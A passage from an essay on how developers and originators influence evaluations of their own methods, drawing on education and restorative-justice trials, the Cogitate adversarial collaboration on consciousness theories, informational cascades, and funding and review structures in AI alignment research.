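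Designers or translators of the tools were authors on 25 studies, none of which disclosed this as a conflict of interest. Six of the 16 journals that published the reviewed studies asked authors to disclose conflicts.

### The same school programme, evaluated twice

Developers might report larger effects because the programmes they choose to study are better. To account for this, *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations of the same programme in the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government archive of education research that meets set standards. Within a programme, studies that developers had run or paid for found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did, after the researchers controlled for other differences.

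The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes an earlier draft, from 2019, which covered 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones. Effects in the developer studies were 70 per cent larger on average, and 80 per cent larger for the 18 programmes with both kinds of study.

Comparing evaluations of the same programme doesn't rule out the high fidelity view, because developers may have helped the schools in their own studies to teach it better. If that were the whole explanation, pupils in the independent studies would have received only about 59 per cent of the benefit the programme could provide. But Wolf and colleagues also found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to leave disappointing results unpublished. A government or foundation that pays for a study usually expects a report whatever the outcome, while a company can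 decide not to release one. Rebecca Wolf told The Hechinger Report that developers probably "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away". A developer who does this has decided that the trial was not a fair test, and nobody else can see the trial or dispute the decision.

Selective publication alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a programme raises test scores by 0.10 standard deviations, and trial results are spread around this figure with a standard error of 0.10. If the developer publishes only the better half of the trials, the published average will be 0.18, or 1.8 times the true effect, even if every trial was run and analysed perfectly. *A framework for learning from null results* suggests that selective publication is a substantial problem in the Clearinghouse, whereas funders who commission trials publish them all.

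Developers also influence results through their choice of test. Cheung and Slavin compared 645 education studies and found effects roughly twice as large on tests the experimenters had written as on independent ones, according to the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021). According to the research-summary site EdCentral, a later review of 373 studies from the Clearinghouse also found larger effects when the people who wrote the test might have had a stake in the programme.

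If better teaching were the whole explanation, pupils should also do better on tests the developers didn't write. The results therefore favour the cynical view, but a developer could reasonably reply that a general reading test may contain too few questions on what a programme teaches to detect a real improvement. A test that covers only what the programme teaches exaggerates the benefit, because pupils in the comparison group had no chance to learn the material. Reporting results from both kinds of test lets readers see how far a claimed benefit extends.

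### A counterexample from restorative justice

Sherman and Strang answered Eisner by citing their own trials of restorative justice conferences, in which offenders meet their victims to discuss the crime and how to make amends. They had evaluated four trials in Canberra themselves and found no average effect on reconvictions. Independent evaluators had assessed eight other trials that the pair had helped to set up, seven in Britain and one in Indianapolis. In those eight trials, the conferences reduced reconvictions by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.29).

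This shows that developers don't always report better results than outsiders, but it is weak evidence about why they usually do. The Canberra conferences replaced prosecution, while most of the British ones were added to the ordinary legal process. The Canberra police also changed leaders repeatedly, and Aboriginal offenders there reacted very badly to the conferences. In Britain, Sherman and Strang still directed the trials while a team under Joanna Shapland measured the results. The British benefits fit the high-fidelity view, because developers were still helping to deliver the conferences.

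The British evaluation was not completely separate either. The government asked Sherman to comment on a draft of Shapland's report. He objected that her measure, whether each offender had been reconvicted at all, was biased against showing success, and suggested counting reconvictions instead. Shapland added that analysis. It showed 27 per cent fewer reconvictions across the seven trials, a statistically significant pattern, although no single trial was significant. Sherman had influenced the choice of measure after the data were in, and the new measure favoured his programme. But anyone could check his objection by comparing the two measures, and Shapland decided whether to accept it.

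Sherman and Strang used this history to argue that reviewers can't reliably tell developers from independent evaluators. In Canberra they had thought of themselves as independent, even while training the police and urging them to refer more cases. Almost none of this had appeared in their published reports. If reviewers often misclassify evaluators, the average gaps they calculate between the two groups' results will be unreliable, and probably too small if the mistakes are random.

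They also argued that independent evaluators can be biased against a programme, perhaps because a failure attracts more attention. In an experiment in Kansas City, independent researchers concluded that police patrols had no effect on crime. Robbery had changed substantially with the level of patrol, but the study covered only 15 areas, too few for the change to be statistically significant. Nearly two decades later, Sherman and a colleague reached the opposite conclusion with a trial of 110 places. The Kansas City researchers treated an insensitive test as a fair one, a mistake researchers can make without being biased.

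### Who decides when a programme is ready

Olds accepted that self-interest distorts some results, but he opposed separating the roles of developer and evaluator. He argued that an independent trial held too early might end a programme that its developers could have made work. Ending Youth Violence Lab's *An Evidence Manifesto* (2023) makes a similar point about youth services. It adds that organisations often rush into trials themselves, because an official endorsement would help them sell their programme.

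Olds's own programme, the Nurse–Family Partnership, shows how long this stage can last. His team began its first trial in 1977, in a mostly white town in New York State. They then spent four years raising $7 million for a second trial with Black mothers in Memphis, where half the nurses quit partway through. After a third trial in Denver, they set a rule that a finding could support public policy only if it appeared in at least two of the three trials. Few developers test their work so thoroughly or, like Olds, turn down early offers to expand.

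By 2009 nurses were delivering the programme in 350 US counties. Olds agreed that an independent American evaluation was important, but he was still asking when the programme would be developed well enough for a trial to be fair. He made a real concession by leaving that decision to others while his team went on improving the programme. Still, it is hard to argue that a programme is ready for public money in hundreds of places but may not be ready for an outsider to test. He was stricter about other countries, where he required a trial by an independent local team before any large-scale investment.

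### What carries over to alignment

These studies measure what happens when developers run or pay for evaluations, not how accurately developers judge whether someone else's trial was fair. They give good reason to expect that an originator's interests can influence such a judgement, but they don't show how often the judgement is wrong.

Researchers in criminology and education can estimate the average gap between developers' results and independent ones because they broadly agree on what counts as success, such as fewer reconvictions or higher reading scores, and have hundreds of trials to compare. A school that reads a developer's claim of a 0.17 standard deviation gain could divide it by 1.7 and expect about 0.10, though the right correction for a particular programme might be quite different. Nobody can calculate a similar correction for debate or factored cognition, because each has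 had few tests, with different tasks, participants and comparisons, and researchers don't agree on how far success with short stories or film reviews would carry over to supervising a far more capable system.

The arrangement in the British trials does not depend on such a history. The originators of debate could train the debaters, since they know best what the method requires, while outsiders chose the questions, kept the answers secret and analysed every result. If debate failed under those conditions, its originators could not easily blame the training. If it succeeded, sceptics could not attribute the result to the originators' analysis, but they might still ask whether another team could train debaters equally well.

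## Consciousness research: rivals who agree on the test beforehand

In the British restorative justice trials, the originators helped to deliver the programme while outsiders measured the results. Neuroscientists who study consciousness have tried a similar division of labour with two rival theories. In 2018 the leading proponents of both theories began to design an experiment together. They agreed on what each theory predicted and what would count against it, and other researchers collected the data. The results went against both theories in some respects, but neither side abandoned its theory.

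Psychologists call this kind of study an adversarial collaboration. People who disagree design it jointly and fix their predictions before anyone collects the data. Kahneman, who also wrote the rules for replication, tried one with Ralph Hertwig, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They disagreed about why people often rate two things together as more likely than one of them alone. Kahneman thought people were judging by resemblance, while Hertwig thought they misread the word "and". In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) describe much enthusiasm in principle for using such studies to break deadlocked debates.

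### The two theories

The cognitive neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene is the main advocate of global neuronal workspace theory. According to this theory, specialised parts of the brain do a lot of work unconsciously, and a person becomes conscious of something when information about it spreads through a network that connects those parts. The spread begins with a sudden burst of activity, called ignition. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is an important part of the network. The network has to update only when something changes, so someone looking at a photograph should show one burst when it appears and another when it disappears, with little activity in between.

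Giulio Tononi originated integrated information theory, and Christof Koch and Melanie Boly are among its other proponents. Tononi starts from features that he thinks every experience has, such as being a unified whole, and works out what a physical system would need in order to have them. On his account, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts influence one another in ways that nobody could reproduce by treating the parts separately. Phi (Φ) measures this. Tononi and his colleagues think phi is highest in the densely connected back of the cortex. They therefore predict that activity there lasts as long as the experience does, and that the prefrontal cortex is not necessary for consciousness.

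Phi and the idea of a workspace are both difficult to test directly, so the two sides agreed to test where and when each theory expects activity in the brain. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that proponents could respond to a bad result by changing their minds about the location and keeping the core of the theory.

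### How the Cogitate Consortium set up the test

Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) describe the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The Cogitate Consortium carried it out.

1. In early 2018 proponents and other researchers met at the Allen Institute in Seattle to list predictions on which the theories differed.
2. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who led the project and favoured neither theory, worked out the experiments with the leading theorists.
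3. They preregistered the design, the predictions and what each possible result would mean for each theory. They left the details of the analysis open.
4. Laboratories with no commitment to either theory collected the data, with at least two laboratories for each recording method.
5. For two of the three methods, the researchers used a third of the data to choose the best analysis. They added those details to the preregistration, then ran the analysis on the other two-thirds.
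6. Each side wrote its own interpretation, which the consortium published with the results.

The proponents' exclusion from the analysis was less clear-cut than this list suggests. The 2023 protocol put "the two theory leaders" on the data-analysis team, but Ferrante and colleagues report that they kept proponents away from both data collection and analysis. The proponents also made one important choice late. Phrases such as "posterior hot zone" had turned out to be too vague to analyse, so the consortium asked each side for an exact list of brain regions, which it received in December 2021, after some data had been collected. The delay probably did little harm, because only early results from the first portion of the data had circulated by then and the lists matched one the consortium had compiled from past studies.

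### What the study found

The researchers showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes. Each picture faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each round, participants watched for two targets. When the targets were a particular face and a particular object, for example, the letters and shapes were irrelevant to the task. This let the researchers separate brain activity linked to seeing a picture from brain activity linked to doing the task.

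They recorded 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

| Prediction | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the picture | Mixed: the prefrontal cortex held its category, but hardly any trace of its orientation | Passed: the back of the cortex held both |
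| What happens while the picture stays on screen | Failed: a burst when it appeared, none when it disappeared | Passed: some activity lasted as long as the picture, though information about orientation faded |
| Which areas act in step | Failed on the agreed measure, passed on one added later | Failed: no lasting link on either measure |

The missing second burst is the most serious failure for the workspace theory. Of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but in the planned analysis none of these responded again when it disappeared. The same analysis found that double response at ten electrodes in other parts of the brain, so it could detect one. Weber's critics fed test pulses into their detectors for the same purpose. A further search without fixed time windows found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, both earlier than predicted.

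Integrated information theory passed the same part of the test by a modest margin. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex, about 4 per cent, stayed active for as long as the picture was visible. This was enough because the consortium had agreed that success on any one feature would avoid a failure. The theory clearly failed on the third prediction. Tononi's side expected areas that recognise faces or objects to stay synchronised with the early visual areas for as long as someone saw the picture. The researchers found only brief synchronisation, mostly at lower frequencies than predicted.

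On that third prediction, the agreed measure supported neither theory. The researchers then tried a second measure that is less sensitive to noise, and it showed the brief link with the prefrontal cortex that the workspace theory predicts. They reported the second measure as a departure from the plan and said they had added it because they found nothing with the first. Readers can therefore give this result less weight than a prediction that passed on the terms both sides had accepted.

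The large samples and strong signals made failures more informative. Ferrante and colleagues credit the high bar set by combining several predictions, but a high bar makes a failure less informative. A true theory with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of three independent tests will pass all three only about 51 per cent of the time (0.8³), so a single failure is no great surprise. Which prediction failed, and how central it was, matters more than how many failed. The consortium had ranked the predictions by importance beforehand, but it had no formula for combining them, and it declined to give a verdict on either theory. It did say that the successful predictions could not count as evidence for one theory in particular, since other theories make them too.

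### What the proponents said afterwards

Boly, Koch and Tononi accepted that the results did not support their prediction about areas staying in step. They thought this was quite possibly because only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also complained that the consortium had relaxed an agreed rule about which electrodes to include, and the consortium's own list of departures confirms this. Ferrante and colleagues reported similar results when they kept only electrodes that the pictures had activated, but the original rule was stricter because it also required the activity to last. Boly, Koch and Tononi also suggested that the areas might stay in step at lower frequencies than they had predicted. That amounts to changing the prediction, and they said openly that the original one might be wrong.

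They were less careful about their successes. They wrote that the results corroborated their claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. An experiment that only records activity can't establish this, because it doesn't show what would happen if the prefrontal cortex stopped working. They also counted the finding about where the brain holds information as support, although the preregistration listed that prediction as non-critical for their theory.

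Dehaene acknowledged that some results challenged the workspace theory but did not think the difficulties "insurmountable given experimental limitations". He stressed the burst at the start, which came even when the picture was irrelevant to the task. He suggested that the burst at the end was missing because participants had noticed each picture, then started thinking about something else before it disappeared. This is plausible, because the experiment was long and the disappearance never mattered. In a separate experiment, people later remembered the pictures, which shows that they saw them but not how long they kept them in mind.

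Dehaene added that his explanation perfectly fitted the prefrontal activity. But prefrontal activity reveals how long people were conscious of a picture only if his theory is true. This is Collins's circle again, applied to a theory of consciousness instead of gravitational waves. Dehaene also proposed escaping it by asking participants how long they kept the picture in mind, or by making its disappearance interesting, for example by having the object slip behind a screen.

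He co-wrote the 2023 protocol, which predicts a burst at the end "if this offset is consciously detected", so he did not invent this excuse after the results. But under the same protocol, the researchers were to assume that people experience each picture for as long as it is on the screen, and nobody measured whether participants noticed it vanish. The two sides had agreed on a conditional prediction but not on how to tell whether the condition was met.

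The prior agreement makes it possible to sort the four main explanations by whether the proponents had prepared for them.

| Explanation for a failure | Before the results | How others could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few electrodes in the early visual areas | Both sides had approved the method, but nobody could control where patients' electrodes lay | Record from more sites in animals |
| The link is at lower frequencies | New: the proponents had predicted faster rhythms | Preregister the new frequencies and repeat the test |
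| People did not notice the picture disappear | The protocol contained the condition but no measure of it | Ask them, or make the disappearance matter |
| The recordings were too coarse to read the prefrontal code | The proponents had approved these methods as the most conclusive available | Record from single neurons |

The agreement did not stop either side from defending its theory, but it made some defences awkward because readers can compare the proponents' later remarks with what they signed. For example, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, a later defence of the workspace theory, gives the predicted time for the first burst in its abstract as 200 to 800 milliseconds after the picture appears. The predicted window in the *Nature* study is 300 to 500 milliseconds, a third as wide.

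The same defence includes the objection that the study could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between seeing something and failing to see it. This is true, since every picture was clearly visible. Both sides knew this from the start and had planned a second experiment in which people would miss some of the pictures. The consortium had not yet reported that experiment when it published the first. Using only visible pictures limits what the first study can show, but it doesn't excuse the failure of predictions that the theory's leaders had endorsed for clearly visible pictures.

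Outsiders can judge the results without relying on either side's account. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes that neither side's central prediction held up fully, and that insensitive methods can't explain the missing burst. The Cogitate Consortium has released the full dataset, and *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026) documents the magnetic recordings for anyone who wants to reanalyse them.

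### The open letter

The consortium had released its first results in June 2023, two years before the *Nature* paper. That autumn, the commentary *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* said that if integrated information theory did not win, its rival "certainly did worse".

In mid-September, 124 scholars published a letter arguing that integrated information theory should be labeled "pseudoscience", Scientific American reported in *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. According to ScienceAlert, media coverage of the June results apparently prompted the letter, which opened with a complaint that journalists had celebrated the theory as a leading one.

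The philosopher David Chalmers, a co-author of both the protocol and the *Nature* study, replied that the theory had many problems but that the charge was like "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". A former doctoral student of Tononi's answered the letter point by point in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*. He claimed to know the theory better than most of the signatories, and to have examined the main problem they raised in more technical detail than anyone else, in papers they had not cited. He said he had nothing to gain, since he no longer worked on the theory or with Tononi. Someone trained by a theory's originator may well understand it better than its critics, and this former student is more credible than a loyal defender because he has published on the theory's faults. Readers can still check his rebuttals without taking his word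 for his expertise or impartiality.

The Conversation explained that both camps feared for their field's reputation. The signatories thought the theory would discredit the field, while their opponents thought an unsupported accusation would do so.

An agreement between rivals binds only the people who made it. Not all of the signatories had agreed that a test of where and when the brain is active was a fair test of Tononi's theory, and it is reasonable to doubt that it was. Dehaene raised a milder version of this doubt in 2025, pointing out that the study had tested none of the theory's mathematics and that any physiologist would expect visual areas to respond for as long as a picture is visible. If he is right, the theory's success on that prediction is only weak evidence for it. But he had helped to plan the test, and he should have said before the data came in that the prediction was too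 easy.

### What the design needs

An adversarial collaboration works best when each side has something to lose. Dehaene's side and Tononi's side each had a reason to make the other commit to exact predictions, so neither could easily arrange a test that only the other could fail. An originator lacks this check when the critics have no theory of their own, because those critics risk nothing if the proposal succeeds. The rivals also need similar standing, or the less prominent side may accept terms that suit the other.

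The theories must also predict different things. In the Cogitate study, adding data from the prefrontal cortex did not help the researchers work out what someone was looking at. Both theories allowed for this, so the result could not favour either. A newer collaboration, Intrepid, seems to have chosen more distinctive predictions. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes a test of whether differences in the brain's connections distort a person's sense of space even where there is no neural activity, as integrated information theory predicts. The project has also decided in advance to combine its results using a Bayesian method that compares how well each theory predicted them. The Cogitate researchers had said their field urgently needed a method like this.

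Such collaborations are slow and expensive. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the Cogitate study as the first in a series, and seven years passed between the first meeting and the *Nature* paper. The pandemic delayed data collection, and the researchers recruited 34 patients with electrodes instead of the planned 50. Neutral laboratories had to learn methods suited to two theories they did not hold. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments that will test some of the proponents' explanations in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record brain activity in finer detail and interfere with it to see what changes. Koch and Tononi are co-authors, so they have again committed themselves before the results.

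### Adversarial collaboration in AI alignment

There is no widely known adversarial collaboration to test a particular alignment proposal, and no widely known preregistered test whose failure criteria the proposal's originator has signed. Christiano's remark about longer debates was informal and gave no numbers. A later tester of debate proposed a more exact condition, but no opponent had agreed to it.

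The nearest equivalent in AI appears to be a forecasting project that Rosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024) describe in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about how much danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. They looked for questions whose answers would change people's minds, but the two groups mostly picked different ones. People who were worried about AI gave high priority to questions about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics generally wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. The project dealt with the size of a risk and didn't test a proposal, but it suggests that a test result that changes one side's mind about a proposal may not change the other's.

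Some alignment disputes already suit this design. On factored cognition, for example, Shah had more faith than Wentworth in identical workers who shared a well-practised protocol. They could agree on a set of puzzles, a training period and the number of solutions that would count against each of their views, then have neutral people run the experiment. The original relay used only 48 hours of volunteers' time, so even a version ten times as large would cost little compared with a brain-imaging study.

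Contrast-consistent search would be harder to test in this way, because its critics were not defending a rival method. Debate has a similar problem, because nobody recommends consultancy, the method researchers usually compare it with. An originator and a critic could still preregister a threshold together, as Glenberg and Kaschak did with their 50 milliseconds. They would need to say how they will check each condition they attach to it, or they could end up arguing as Dehaene and the consortium did over whether anyone had noticed the picture disappear.

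## How an originator's verdict spreads through a small field

Glenberg and Kaschak agreed on a threshold before testing their own finding, which showed they were prepared to accept a failure. Tests of alignment proposals rarely include such an agreement. A researcher who hears that a proposal has failed usually has no time to study the experiment, and may ask what the originator thought of it instead. If several people do this and pass the answer on, one person's verdict can become the field's opinion even though hardly anyone has checked it.

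### What an objection is worth

The weight Ruth's objection deserves depends on how often she objects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her method has a 30 per cent chance of being sound and any test of it has a 40 per cent chance of being unfair. A fair test fails a sound method 20 per cent of the time and an unsound one 90 per cent of the time. An unfair test fails either kind 90 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the method would fail 774 times.

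| | Failed a fair test | Failed an unfair test |
|---|---|---|
| Sound method | 36 | 108 |
| Unsound method | 378 | 252 |

The method is sound in 144 of those 774 cases, so someone who knows only that it failed should lower their confidence in it from 30 per cent to about 19 per cent.

Ruth now says the test was unfair. Suppose she would say this about 90 per cent of the unfair tests her method fails. The next table shows how confident a reader should be in the method after hearing from her, depending on how often she also objects to fair tests.

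| Fair tests she objects to | Confidence if she objects | Confidence if she accepts the result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 11% |
| 50% | 22% | 12% |
| 90% | 19% | 19% |

If Ruth rarely objects to fair tests, her objection should bring readers' confidence almost back to the original 30 per cent. If she objects to nearly every failure, they learn almost nothing from her objection, and their confidence should stay near 19 per cent, however well she understands the method. Her objection can't raise their confidence above 30 per cent, because showing that a test was unfair only removes a reason for doubt.

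A record of accepting fair tests therefore gives an objection its weight, and even a short record helps. Suppose a reader thinks Ruth is equally likely to object to 10 per cent or 90 per cent of fair tests. Her objection would then bring the reader's confidence to 22 per cent. But if she had previously accepted a failure in a test that everyone else also thought fair, the reader should be 90 per cent sure that she objects to only 10 per cent of fair tests. Her next objection would bring the reader's confidence to 26 per cent.

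Some originators in alignment have made concessions like this. Christiano helped publish the obfuscated arguments that defeated debate, and an originator of contrast-consistent search agreed with most of Roger's criticisms. But they have judged too few tests for anyone to estimate how selective they are. Readers can also count a concession in the originator's favour only if they have their own reasons for thinking the test was fair, and people often disagree about whether it was.

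Repetition can make an objection seem stronger than it is. With the numbers above, if Ruth is selective, a reader who hears that the test failed should be 47 per cent sure it was unfair, and 89 per cent sure after hearing her objection. If two colleagues each mention the objection and the reader thinks they reached it independently, that figure rises to 99 per cent. It should stay at 89 per cent if both colleagues got the objection from Ruth.

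### When people stop using their own evidence

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explain in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* how people can follow one another into a mistake even if all of them reason well. In a deference cascade, which they call an informational cascade, each person adopts the verdict of those who spoke earlier and sets aside their own evidence.

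Suppose researchers decide one after another whether a test was fair. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three, and hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence for them.

1. The first researcher goes by her own evidence.
2. The second can work out what the first one's evidence was. If his own agrees, he gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and he goes by his own.
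3. If the first two verdicts match, the third researcher gives the same verdict whatever her own evidence is, because it is outnumbered two to one.
4. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have said this anyway. He has only the first two verdicts to go on, so he follows them too, as does everyone after him.

The first two researchers are both right with a probability of 4/9 and both wrong with a probability of 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the third and fourth start again as if nobody had spoken. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is therefore

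(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

In the original model, people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, and the group is wrong slightly more often, two times in seven. A larger group does no better, because once a cascade starts, later verdicts add no information. If 25 people wrote down their evidence and went with the majority of it, they would be wrong only about 4 per cent of the time.

Suppose the originator speaks first and everyone adopts that verdict. If the originator is no more accurate than anyone else, the group will be wrong one time in three. How accurate the originator must be for the group to benefit from following depends on what people would do otherwise.

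| What people would do otherwise | How often they would be wrong | Accuracy the originator must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Each relies only on their own evidence | 33% | 67% |
| They decide in turn, hearing earlier verdicts | 20% | 80% |
| Twenty-five people pool their evidence | 4% | 96% |

If an originator is right 75 per cent of the time, each researcher would do better to follow the originator than to trust their own evidence. All of them therefore follow, and the group is wrong 25 per cent of the time instead of 20. Ohio State University's lecture notes on the model, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, call this the problem of fashion leaders. If the first person to speak knows even slightly more than everyone else, they all copy that person. Everyone from the third person onwards would do better if the first speaker knew slightly less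 than the others, because the second speaker would then reveal some new evidence.

Nobody in this model is timid, dishonest or concerned with fitting in, which makes it useful for thinking about small fields, where people might otherwise attribute all agreement to loyalty. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with conformity that people maintain by punishing dissent, which small shocks can't break. A cascade is fragile because it starts from so little evidence. After two matching verdicts, people should be 80 per cent sure of the answer. One contrary public result, as reliable as a single person's evidence, lowers this to 67 per cent. People whose own evidence is also contrary then have equally strong evidence on both sides, so they go back to using their own, and their verdicts inform other people again. If a field kept its opinion after several good replications had contradicted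 it, deference alone would be a poor explanation.

Unlike the people in the model, alignment researchers publish their reasons and argue about them, as Barnes did with Irving over the title of the prover-estimator paper. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when people can see the earlier evidence as well as the verdicts, a long enough run of contrary evidence will change the group's mind. But a public argument between two well-known researchers doesn't show how many others had quietly adopted one side's view, because people who defer have little reason to post. Researchers' evidence also may not be independent. Twenty-five people who had all read the same two papers and the same forum thread could pool what they know and still be wrong far more often than 4 per cent of the time.

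### Newcomers after a leading scientist dies

An originator can also influence which tests happen. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for this kind of influence in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They then took 3,076 narrow subfields in which those scientists had recently published and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died.

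After the death, papers by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The gap widened over time, and within five years the newcomers' extra papers had fully made up for the decline. Most of the new authors were outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere. The number of non-collaborators' papers that ended up among the most cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while the number of rarely cited ones hardly changed.

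Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the famous scientists had used their power to keep other people out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, and only three had edited journals. The increase was about 13 per cent in subfields that had lost a scientist with more citations than the median, and about 4 per cent where the scientist had fewer. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure. The inference is reasonable, but publication records are not direct evidence of what the outsiders were thinking.

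The dead scientists' colleagues may have had more direct control. In the most eminent scientists' subfields, the number of papers by newcomers rose by about 14 per cent where few or none of the scientist's co-authors had sat on grant panels, but did not rise where more of them had. Azoulay and colleagues warn that such comparisons show only correlations, and several of the differences they report between types of subfield could be due to chance.

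The study does not show that the dead scientists had been wrong or had judged tests unfairly. The newcomers' papers mostly added to existing work without overturning it. The newcomers also did not publish more in total, because they wrote less in the subfields they had come from. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper by Azoulay and colleagues said that star scientists tend to stay in charge "a bit too long". The published abstract omits this, and the conclusion calls the effect on society ambiguous. It also suggests that gatekeeping could help a very young field by letting people build on shared assumptions.

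That reservation applies to alignment. Azoulay and colleagues also caution against applying their findings to fields that work differently from the life sciences, where American medical schools alone employed more than 200,000 academic staff in 2015. The study still suggests a risk that a researcher who doubts that debate works may choose another subject, even if nobody discourages them. The field then loses a critical test, and nobody can tell because an experiment that was never run leaves no record.

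### Who pays for alignment research and who reviews it

There is no official count of alignment researchers, and people disagree about where the field's boundary lies, but certainly far fewer people can judge a particular proposal in detail than work on making AI safe. Even the three people who corrected the prover-estimator theorem then became co-authors of the paper. This credited them properly, but it also gave three independent checkers a stake in the method.

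Funding for this work is very unequal. Ohio State University's *Event Recap*, a report on a 2026 meeting with two funders, gives examples of the funding available to academics. One funder, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, had awarded $92,364 to one staff member there for work on language model safety, and $500,000 to a team of three for AI safety research. It was also offering between $300,000 and $1 million for methods that detect and reduce deception in language models. The other funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has directed more than $4 billion in grants for all purposes since 2014.

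In July 2026 Resolution, a new non-profit, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, about 300 times the size of the grant that Coefficient, under its old name, made to Ought. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the Resolution grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026).

Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's three originators, helped to launch the research organisation Resolution in June 2026, when it was called Sequent. After OpenAI he had worked at DeepMind and had then become chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Two weeks after the launch, he announced the change of name because a friend's start-up was already called Sequent. He wrote about the organisation as "we", but his profile on the forum still listed him as the institute's chief scientist, under the institute's older name, and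 gave no title at Resolution.

Irving has therefore helped to invent a method, judged earlier tests of it, worked for a public body that funds research on it, and helped to set up an organisation with money to fund more. This does not suggest that he or anyone else has acted improperly. His best-known judgement about the tests was that they were too weak to reveal obfuscated arguments, which made the evidence for his own method look worse. He has also tried to bring in outsiders, through posts that include *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* and a list of research topics in cognitive science for the institute's grant programme.

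Irving's position could still influence others even if he doesn't try to use it. A young researcher who wants to publish a critical test of debate may also hope to work at Resolution, which pays well above usual university and non-profit rates. They might also want to apply for the part of the grant that supports alignment research elsewhere. They might therefore soften a conclusion or choose another topic, even if Irving would have welcomed the criticism.

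Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a basic grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs, not on its research findings. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is the only funder for now. The announcement does not describe any outside review of the research. That is normal for an announcement, and Resolution may well submit its papers to conferences or invite criticism in other ways.

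Resolution says its money will speed up progress on alignment or uncover evidence of why alignment is hard, so a negative result would not necessarily count as a failure. It plans to approach other funders after it has demonstrated success. Those funders will have to decide whether it has succeeded, and if they ask the few people who know the subject well, they may be asking Resolution's own staff or people it supports.

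Resolution does theoretical work partly because theory offers more ways to check an answer than experiments that only try to improve a score. This is true of proofs, as the correction to the prover-estimator theorem showed. But a correct proof doesn't show that its assumptions hold in practice. Mathematicians can confirm what follows if honest arguments are stable and human judges are unbiased, but somebody still has to test whether they are and decide whether the test was fair.

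### Checks that do not rely on the originator

Researchers could leave the decision to conference reviewers, who usually don't know whose work they are reading. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested its own reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by giving the same papers to two committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but does not expect them to check every line.

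Conference review is therefore poor at settling whether one test was fair, because too much depends on which reviewers a paper gets. But those errors don't systematically favour the originator, so they tend to cancel out over many papers, whereas a bias in one direction doesn't. The errors cancel out only if each set of reviewers decides independently. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, a referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper should lean towards rejecting it too. After two rejections, a third referee may have good reason to ignore their own opinion.

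Kirgis and colleagues considered conference review too unreliable for judging research by AI systems, so they had originators judge it instead. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and further credit for experiments to write a paper good enough for the conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

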